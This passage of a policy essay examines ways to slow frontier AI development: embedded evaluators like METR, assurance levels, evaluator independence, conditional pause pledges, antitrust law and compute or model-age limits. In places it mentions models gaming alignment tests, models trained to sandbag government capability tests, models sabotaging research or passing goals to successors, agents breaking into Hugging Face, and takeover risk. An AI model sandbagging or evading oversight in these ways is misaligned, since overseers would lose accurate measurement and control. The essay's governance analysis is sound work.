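The access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. The private version of its report expressed more doubt, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that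 one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers more reassurance than Anthropic's own researchers had.

OpenAI has taken a weaker version of the same step. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Having METR at both companies could matter for later steps, because rivals find it socially and legally hard to show each other their private data. A shared evaluator could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping an agreement.

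### What can an evaluator vouch for?

Document review is the least demanding kind of verification. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and question framing. Reading was enough to find those flaws, but a reader who has only the company's document can't tell whether its factual claims are true or what it leaves out.

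An evaluator who can test the model learns more about that model, but not about the versions the company uses internally or how managers respond to a bad result. To learn about those, evaluators need records, conversations with staff and some view of training. Continuing access also lets them update their findings, which can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it.

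*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) turns these differences into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that works on how to verify claims about AI.

| Level | What the auditors work from | What they can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | A claim about a particular system, if the company's information is right | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
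| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's word | A claim about risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | A firmer company-wide claim, without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to expose any deception that matters | A claim that the company has not materially deceived the auditors | Not yet feasible |

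METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. That level is probably enough to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether its public risk report matches its private one. In these cases the company has invited the evaluators in and has limited reasons to fool them.

A limit on pace is different because cheating on it could be worth billions of dollars. To confirm that a developer is keeping to such a limit, evaluators would have to establish that it has no undisclosed training run, such as one on computers rented under another name. That comes close to ruling out material deception, an assurance reserved for AAL-4. So the second and third steps of Amodei's plan may require a level of verification that nobody can yet provide. Campaigners who insisted on complete verification before any limits would wait a long time, and those who settled for AAL-2 would have to choose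 limits that are hard to break secretly.

Access alone doesn't provide assurance either. When METR moved in, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Staffing is also a constraint. Gyges (2026) noted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

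An evaluator with excellent access is of little use if it has reasons to please the company, and the most obvious reason is money. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. But it accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for the use of their models, and Gyges objects that these are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a program at the research organization RAND to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the foundation meant the money for METR.

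Accenture's position is more compromised. Anthropic will pay it directly, although Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, a group of evaluation organizations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Accenture appears to fail that condition, but it can hire evaluators on a scale that METR can't. Until someone creates a large fund that developers don't control, campaigners will often have to choose between an independent evaluator and a large one.

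Letting developers choose their evaluators can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators use different methods, and each independently has a 20% chance of passing a risky model. A developer that knows their methods well enough to predict their verdicts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that would pass it. If someone else assigned an evaluator at random, the model would have a 20% chance of passing. Anthropic's proposed rating and assignment system is meant to prevent this practice, known as evaluator shopping. Rating matters as well as assignment, because choosing at random from a list of lenient evaluators would achieve little.

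A simpler remedy is to require two evaluators for the same risk and let a model pass only if both approve. In the example, even if the developer chooses the evaluators, the chance that it could find two lenient ones is 26%. The open letter asks developers to host several organizations, but across different risk areas, so their work might not overlap enough to have this effect.

Nobody has set up the rating and assignment system, so Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators and can presumably decline to invite them back. That gives it influence even over an evaluator that takes no money. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot address the use of future access as leverage. The standard also does not cover a company's job offers to an evaluator during the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues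 propose a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors.

The two groups already have many personal and financial ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a revolving door between industry and the forum's twelve members, many of which grew on donations from the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to the movement. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

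METR's record so far suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. But one example can't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release, when independence would matter most.

Control over publication has been the weakest part of the arrangement. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, METR had far deeper access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most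 informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Deeper access probably leads to heavier redaction, because evaluators see more that a company has good reason to keep secret. METR won the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The open letter would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

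### Promising to meet a standard that someone else will set later

Campaigners can ask for a commitment before they know exactly what evaluators should require. In the chicken-breed promises, companies left the technical details to the certifier G.A.P., which had more expertise than either side. This let advocates secure a commitment while companies were willing to make one.

An AI developer could similarly promise that from 2028 it will not deploy a model, even internally, until the model passes the loss-of-control tests that a named body requires at that time. The promise would need a fallback, such as the developer's strictest existing tests, in case the body had not published any by then. Otherwise the developer would benefit from delays in publishing the tests and might have reason to cause them.

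AI has several bodies that could do part of the job:

- METR has the expertise, and it prototyped the approach on which many developers later built their safety frameworks. But its mission is to discover and publish evidence, and it has few staff for certifying an entire industry.
- The AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard, and evaluators including METR and SecureBio were early adopters. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, such as their independence, and does not say how safe a model must be.
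- CAISI has the authority of the US government, but the doubts about its staff and tools apply here too.

Brundage and colleagues recommend something closer to what Johnston wanted in 2023, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Because it would supervise auditors, it would still need a separate technical standard for models, though it could use its accreditation rules to decide whose tests count.

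For now, a developer could make a meaningful promise to host evaluators on whatever terms a future version of AEF-1 requires. A similar promise about how safe its models will be would be harder to make, because there is no obvious body whose future standard it could promise to meet.

Developers also have more reason than food companies to refuse an open-ended promise, because nobody knows what a safety standard written in 2028 would cost them. Getting a company to accept a later standard is also much easier than getting it to pay for one, and food companies have mostly failed to deliver even the chicken promises.

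### Do evaluators need limits before they can be useful?

An auditor normally compares what a company does with a rule. If developers have agreed to no limits, evaluators have nothing to enforce, and their presence may make a company look safer than it is. Gyges makes a related complaint about the comparison with bank supervisors, who work for the government and can bring serious legal consequences, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would meet that objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure encourages a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself.

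Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a more technical version of the objection, arguing that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to game it. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the science of evaluation.

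Cotra still wants outsiders inside the companies, but would have them work more like scientists than auditors. They would form hypotheses about the risks, investigate them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Publishing would let competitors copy safety methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry join the debate over standards, and readers judge how good the evaluators were. Once people shared an understanding of the risk, they could write technical standards and enforce them across the industry. Cotra's order is access, evidence, standards, then verification, which answers the objection by giving evaluators useful work before any limits exist.

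METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this view. Cotra says a careful reader of the published report can interpret the attack about as well as the investigators can. Weeks later, Amodei gave the agents' behavior as one of his two reasons for slowing AI down, and he cited the investigation when describing it. The attack would have alarmed people even without METR's work, but the investigation gave them a detailed account of how the agents acted together.

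The November assessment gives weaker support for putting verification first. It could have supplied the best evidence yet for a limit on automated R&D, but most of the informative parts are missing from the public version. It also didn't put the issue on the agenda, because Amodei had named the acceleration as his first concern two months earlier. Evaluators' findings can build the case for limits only if people outside the company can read them. Campaigners who demand access first should therefore care as much about the redaction terms as about the number of evaluators or what they may see.

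The review of the risk report also shows that verification works better when a company has already written down a standard to check against. If Anthropic had not set an early warning threshold, METR could not have said that the July models had plausibly crossed it. In that respect, the verification-first ladder depends on the safety frameworks it is supposed to improve on. METR could publish its finding but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

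## Can a conditional promise to pause come first?

Some campaigners would begin with a promise to stop instead of with access for evaluators. They ask the chief executive of each frontier developer to say publicly that the company will pause if every other major developer credibly does the same. A company could make that promise in an afternoon, without admitting anyone to its offices or changing its plans. Later steps would give the promise its content:

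1. Each chief executive makes the conditional promise in public.
2. The developers agree on terms, such as what counts as pausing and what ends a pause.
3. Outsiders verify that each developer has stopped.
4. Governments turn the arrangement into an agreement that they enforce.

### The campaign since September 2025

The protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) demands only the first step from the companies, a conditional promise to pause. In September 2025 it protested at Google DeepMind and asked the company's CEO, Demis Hassabis, to commit to stopping if every other developer did, including those in China and the US.

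At Davos the following January, a questioner asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He replied "I think so", but said it would take international collaboration, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei also wanted a slower pace, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Hassabis's answer is weak evidence for the organizers' conclusion that public pressure works. In 2023 he had refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, because only the signers would have stopped and nobody would have monitored them. The question at Davos assumed that the other developers would stop too, so he might have given the same answer before any protest.

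On 28 February 2026, protesters in London marched from OpenAI's office to Google's and Meta's, asking chief executives to publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026), whose British branch helped organize the march, counted more than 300 people and called such support "the first step towards binding international regulation".

Three weeks later, Stop The AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported "dozens" of protesters, while exchange4media's *'Stop the AI Race'* (2026) reported nearly 200. The organizers' event page lists 189 attendees, but that figure probably comes from registrations rather than a headcount.

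The group planned a second San Francisco march for 27 June and held it on 11 July. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) put the crowd in the "low hundreds". Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general, and came because this one had a clear objective that companies could conceivably meet. The demand has the advantage of attracting people who would avoid a broader protest. But a few hundred marchers can't do much harm to companies this large, so the campaign depends on executives finding the request awkward to refuse.

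### Expecting to pause and promising to pause

By July the marchers wanted each chief executive to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" on the stated condition. Anthropic has come closest to such a commitment in *When AI builds itself*, which its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published in June. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems for verifying a pause existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

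In September the leaders went further on pacing, though not on pausing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing within nine hours of its publication.

| | What they would do | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| The marchers' demand | Commit to pausing | Every other major lab in the world credibly does the same |
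| Hassabis, January | Thinks he would advocate a pause | Every company and country joins in |
| Anthropic, June | Expects to slow down or temporarily pause | Verification systems exist, and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same |
| Altman, September | Agrees "that we need to pace the frontier" | None stated |
| Hassabis, September | Calls the direction of Amodei's essay correct | The details need working through |

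The organizers object that a company that expected to pause and then carried on would only have made a wrong prediction, not broken a promise. They have a recent reason to care about the difference, because in February Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

The wording is loose in other ways too. "Slow down or temporarily pause" would cover a modest slowdown. Anthropic's first condition also depends on systems that don't yet exist, although the company said it would help build them.

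Sloan was more generous and found the spirit of the marchers' demand in Anthropic's passage, despite "a few extra clauses". That reading has some merit because, as Anthropic pointed out, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides whether those conditions are met. Nobody has settled any of these, so a company that says "expect" may be honest about how little it can promise. The organizers are right that it would be easier to hold Anthropic to a commitment, but a commitment without those terms would still leave the company many ways to excuse not pausing.

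The September endorsements didn't satisfy the campaign either. About a week later, Stop The AI Race announced another march, ending at City Hall, to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to impose a pause on frontier development in the city. The campaign was now asking a government to act before the companies had agreed on any terms.

### Why the promise is cheap

Suppose a pause would cost a developer as much as the training limit in the earlier example, with 10 units in direct costs and 50 from falling behind rivals. If every rival also paused, the developer would bear only the 10 units in direct costs. If it sees a 5% chance that every rival will ever pause, promising to pause only if they all do costs it an average of 0.5 units, a quarter of the cost of publishing a safety framework.

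A developer that intends to pause and one that intends to find an excuse when the time comes can both make the promise, so outsiders learn little from it about which kind they are dealing with.

The leaders' replies keep stopping short of the promise, which is odd if it would burden them so little. Perhaps ignoring a few hundred marchers is easier still, as Cognition may have found with its petition. Or executives may see drawbacks that the calculation leaves out, such as lawsuits or pressure to take the next step. If so, a chief executive who made the promise would reveal more than you would infer from the 0.5 units.

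### Would a developer keep it?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard comparison for this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. With invented numbers, the outcomes for one developer might be worth:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
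|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 4 | 1 |

If these numbers are right, the promise is worthless, because once the rival pauses, the developer gets 3 for keeping its word and 4 for breaking it. Anthropic describes the same temptation, noting that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

But a developer may not want to win that way. If its leaders fear losing control of the AI they would build, continuing alone might be worth only 2. Pausing is then the best response to a rival that pauses, and the remaining question is whether the rival will. If p is the chance that it will, the developer should pause when

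3p > 2p + 1(1 − p)

which means when p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A chief executive who makes the conditional promise is in effect claiming to be in this situation and not in a prisoner's dilemma.

A public promise can also help make the claim true. Suppose the developer does value continuing alone at 4, but breaking its word would reduce that value by 1.5 because staff would leave and it would lose political trust. Continuing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by pausing, and the developer should pause if p is above two-thirds. The penalty works only if people can see that the condition was met and the developer continued anyway.

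### What changes once everyone has promised

Every leader gives roughly the same reason for not stopping: the others would carry on. Promises from all of them would weaken that excuse. A chief executive could still say that nobody can check whether rivals have stopped, but that is an argument for working on verification, which is the campaigners' next goal. The promises could therefore serve as a precedent, one of the four kinds of hook.

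Conditional promises would not start a pause, however. If every developer promises to stop when all the others do, they can all keep their promises either by pausing together or by racing on forever, so they also need a signal to begin.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggest in *Coordinated Pausing* that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and the other developers should pause work on similar models. They would resume once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge for staff instead of companies. Researchers would promise to leave their work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier developer signed the same pledge. Anyone could count the signatures, so no executive would have to judge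 whether the condition had been met.

Five legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois disclosure laws want developers to go straight to the second and third steps. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls on developers to set up a pacing framework immediately, negotiated among themselves and open to independent verification. The legislators said they were asking the companies because AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act.

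### "Credibly" and "every other major lab"

An early page for the March event said that independent auditors would make sure everyone complied. The organizers' later page for the same march left out the auditors, and by July the only remaining safeguard was the word "credibly". Without an agreed judge, each company can decide for itself that a rival's pause isn't credible, and then carry on without admitting that it has broken its promise.

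It is equally unclear which labs count as "major." In March the organizers put their question to Amodei, Altman and Musk. For the second San Francisco march they named Hassabis, Amodei and Altman, while the London marchers had also gone to Meta. By the organizers' account, Amodei said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race, but there are many more developers.

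The length of the list matters because the promise takes effect only if everyone on it pauses. Suppose a developer will pause only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will. If it has three rivals and each is independently 90% likely to pause, the chance that all three do is 73%, so it pauses. With five such rivals, the chance falls to 59%, so it doesn't.

Chinese developers are the hardest case. If "every other major lab in the world" includes them, a single Chinese company can release every American company from its promise by continuing development. If it doesn't, few American executives would promise to stop while a Chinese competitor catches up. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was having the same change of heart.

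Anthropic's call for a pause also met some suspicion there. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

Amodei's September plan partly avoids the problem by asking for less. He wrote that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but that those projects would pull ahead if the slowdown went further. If the lead were six months, American developers could together slow down by six months without waiting for Beijing. The marchers' condition can't be partly met in this way. It would produce a longer pause if China joined and possibly none if China didn't.

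### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a 28 July statement by employees of frontier developers, is the best-known call for coordination. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when a congressman endorsed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026).

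Most employees did not sign. A tally in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the share of staff who signed at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, using company sizes estimated from LinkedIn. But the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Unlike a conditional promise, the statement addresses the government instead of the signers' employers, asks for tools instead of a pause, and doesn't say what the signers or their companies would do once the tools existed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

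It also put less pressure on the companies than an employee petition usually does. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the mild wording had made so many signatures possible. Both are probably right, since fewer people would have signed a promise to pause, but the public would have learned more about each of them.

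Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was blunter in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*: "It is their company. They could just stop." OpenAI had just briefly paused some of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So a company can stop for its own reasons without a promise from anyone else. Anthropic answers that a pause by one developer mainly changes which developer is ahead.

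The statement is most useful to the ladder as a reason to build the tools for the third step. Anthropic said it expects to slow down if verification systems exist. A government that built those systems would meet the first of Anthropic's two conditions, and outsiders could then see how reliable the expectation was.

### The antitrust problem

The second step, in which developers agree on terms, may be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing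 and releasing products.

Even a court that weighed the benefits might refuse to count safety among them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since its catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who have no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

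A company's legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. A developer that pauses by itself is fairly safe because it has agreed to nothing, while a formal pact is the most dangerous option. In a middle option, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause hold are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed.

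The promise the marchers want would probably be legally safer than a pact, because each chief executive would make it alone. But each promise would depend on what competitors do, so if every chief executive made one, a plaintiff could describe the promises as an exchange of offers.

On 18 September, six days after the leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement. They cited the leaders' public support for slowing down, which is less than a promise to pause. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. If statements of support can lead to a lawsuit, the companies' lawyers have a reason to prefer "expect" to "commit".

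Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. The agencies had already opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked for protection for joint safety work by AI companies. Guidance would make safety talks less risky, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing.

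A statute would solve more of the problem. If the law required developers to stop at a certain threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. This makes the ladder's order awkward, because developers need legal protection when they negotiate terms, but the ladder doesn't involve governments until the end. Campaigners could ask for a narrow waiver at the same time as the promise. Or they could leave the terms to a regulator, so that the companies would have nothing to agree on among themselves. The SAFE AI Act would do this by letting CAISI require each company to limit its pace.

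## Can binding limits come first and be refined later?

The ladders described so far introduce enforceable limits late because people must first learn how to write and check them. A limits-first ladder starts with a rule crude enough for auditors to check almost at once. Finer rules replace it as regulators and auditors gain experience.

This order changes a developer's incentives in the later steps. In the other ladders, each step tends to restrict the developer more than the one before. Here the first step is the most restrictive, and later steps loosen some of the limits. A developer barred from training new models has a strong reason to admit auditors if their presence would let it resume some training.

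The drawback is that no earlier concession has made the first step easier to win. In the example from the first section, the campaign could inflict a loss of 12 units on the developer, while accepting the training limit meant a loss of 60. A limits-first ladder therefore almost always needs a government, probably a frightened one, to impose the first step.

The most detailed version is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in August 2026, about a week after the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put an international agreement before any serious domestic regulation. The August proposal starts with US law, partly because the group thinks the US government could slow AI development right away with almost no preparation.

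The proposal has four options: a pause, minimum shares of computing power, an age limit on the models used for research, and a maximum level of risk. The group would generally take them in that order, from easiest to hardest to run, but would pick only one of the middle two.

### A pause that auditors can check

The pause would temporarily ban companies from making frontier models more capable, including models they use only internally. One simple way to enforce it is to require each company to use all its computing power for inference (running existing models) for outside customers. Any computers not serving those customers would have to stay idle.

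Auditors would check that the work a company reports as customer work is actually for customers. They would not have to judge a model's capabilities or a researcher's intentions, because any training run would break the rule. The group thinks interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough, although it would prefer auditors inside the companies.

A company could still use the pause to stockpile training data. An outside firm could pose as an ordinary customer, generate data with the company's models and sell it back, or the company could save its customers' conversations to train on later. The group would have companies agree to do neither. The rule would allow engineers to keep making existing models cheaper to run, but frontier training would stop during the pause.

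The group sees the pause as a stopgap until someone sets up a rule that lets training resume. It might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far off.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects politicians to impose crude limits like these whether or not anyone recommends them. Once the speed of AI alarms them, he expects them to ask for a well-designed way to slow it down. If nobody has one, they may shut down a company or two, ban new releases or direct all computing power to outside customers. Leicht considers these measures poor policy and thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and later resume in a worse position. The AI Futures Project is more willing to accept a crude start, but both want people to work out the finer rules before a crisis.

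### Minimum shares of computing power

Under the next option, companies could resume training, but with far fewer resources. In the group's example, each company has to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI models as researchers.

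For the 70%, auditors would again look for disguised customers. For the 25%, they would check that the company had published the work, without having to decide whether it counted as safety research.

The group chose publication because it doubts that a regulator could make that decision. A company knows much more than its regulator about its own experiments, and most research probably serves both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. Publication removes most of the reason to cheat. Suppose an experiment uses $10 million of computing power and would give the company a $30 million advantage over its rivals if the result stayed secret. If the company has to publish, its rivals get the result too, and it has spent $10 million without gaining an advantage over them.

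But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid giving it away, and the results would be less informative about their most important models. So the group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies effectively used it all for capabilities. Companies could withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, if regulators had approved this in advance, and researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies published any progress on capabilities. The share would rise toward 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much else.

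The group also wants the government to measure the capabilities of models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress is still too fast. It suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests to keep the government from tightening the shares. Auditors could train the models further on research tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and use AI models to search the company's research records for signs of the deception.

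To project the effect, the group assumes that the shares start at Automated Coder, its name for the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumes that the published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so capabilities research effectively gets 10%. In this projection, the shares add time, but mostly while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

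### A nine-month age limit

The alternative to shares is a rule that only models that finished training at least nine months ago may do or assist with AI R&D. Nine months is a best guess. Companies could still train and sell new models, so the public would probably get each model before the company could use it for research.

Auditors would have to decide whether what a newer model was doing counted as AI R&D. That takes more judgment than spotting a training run, but the group thinks auditors could learn to do it. The main loophole would be any exemptions that let newer models do safety research, testing and monitoring, because a company could disguise other research as one of these. The group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse, or allow AI-assisted safety research only on the computers whose output the company publishes. The rule would also need to define when training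 ends. Otherwise a company could keep improving an old model and count its age from the original run.

The group's model projects that the age limit would allow faster progress than the shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones, which is closer to what the group wants. While AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so the rule barely slows a company down. When AI improves quickly, the old model is far behind and research slows down a lot. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, because it will have little effect if they are right. The age limit also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

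### A maximum level of risk

The last option limits the chance of catastrophe directly, rather than through proxies such as computing shares and model ages. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much risk each company will create over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would become the company's score, and the government would set a maximum score.

This would reward precautions that the simpler rules don't count. A company could lower its score by using an algorithm that was safer but ten times less efficient, or by withdrawing a model it had caught trying to pass its own goals to its successor. If it could make a strong case that its next model was safe, it could also move faster than under fixed shares.

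The group illustrates the maximum with rough numbers. It supposes that AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to get from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance that it irreversibly took over along the way. It also supposes that a good risk assessment system could cut that chance to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China.

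Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. Dividing 40% by 54 gives 0.74%, but that is slightly too low, because each month's risk applies only if no takeover has happened yet. If m is the risk per company per month, and it stays constant, then

(1 − m)⁵⁴ = 0.6

which gives m = 0.94%, or roughly 1%. The same calculation for 75% gives 2.5%, so the limit would cut each company's monthly risk by more than half.

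The 18-month figure assumes full speed, however, and a slowdown should lengthen it. Over 30 months, a total risk of 40% would allow an average of only 0.57% per company per month. But the early months are probably safer than the late ones, so the maximum for any single month would have to be higher than that average.

The AI Futures Project itself calls the 1% threshold "enormously high" in one sense. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit. The failure would also be far worse than a plane crash, since humanity would permanently lose control of its future and might die out.

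The group still uses this number because it is estimating what the US could achieve alone without falling behind China. Even 1% might be very hard to reach. A company might need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than anyone expected, and assessors would have to believe that managers would follow it.

The weakness of this option is that a company can evade it by persuasion. Auditors can show that a computer was training a model, but a company could argue for months over whether its risk is 0.8% or 1.2%. METR's existing cross-company risk report gives no numerical estimates, and Cotra's complaint that risk claims are too vague to verify applies here. The assessors would also have to agree on which event they were predicting. A billion deaths would be unmistakable but would come far too late for a government to respond. A chief executive's loss of the ability to switch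 off the company's own data center would come earlier but is harder to define.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for limits within hours of each other. Amodei's proposed speed limit is a short version of the nine-month rule. It would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

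| | Amodei's speed limit | OpenAI's shared limits |
|---|---|---|
| First limit | 60 to 90 days | None given |
| How it changes | An agency can lengthen the wait | Limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve |
| What lets a developer proceed | The end of the wait | Showing that its safeguards are sufficient for the next threshold |
| What someone has to measure | Days, and whether a model is significantly more capable | Capability, using a score called perplexity |
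| Who would oversee it | A qualified agency | Nobody named |

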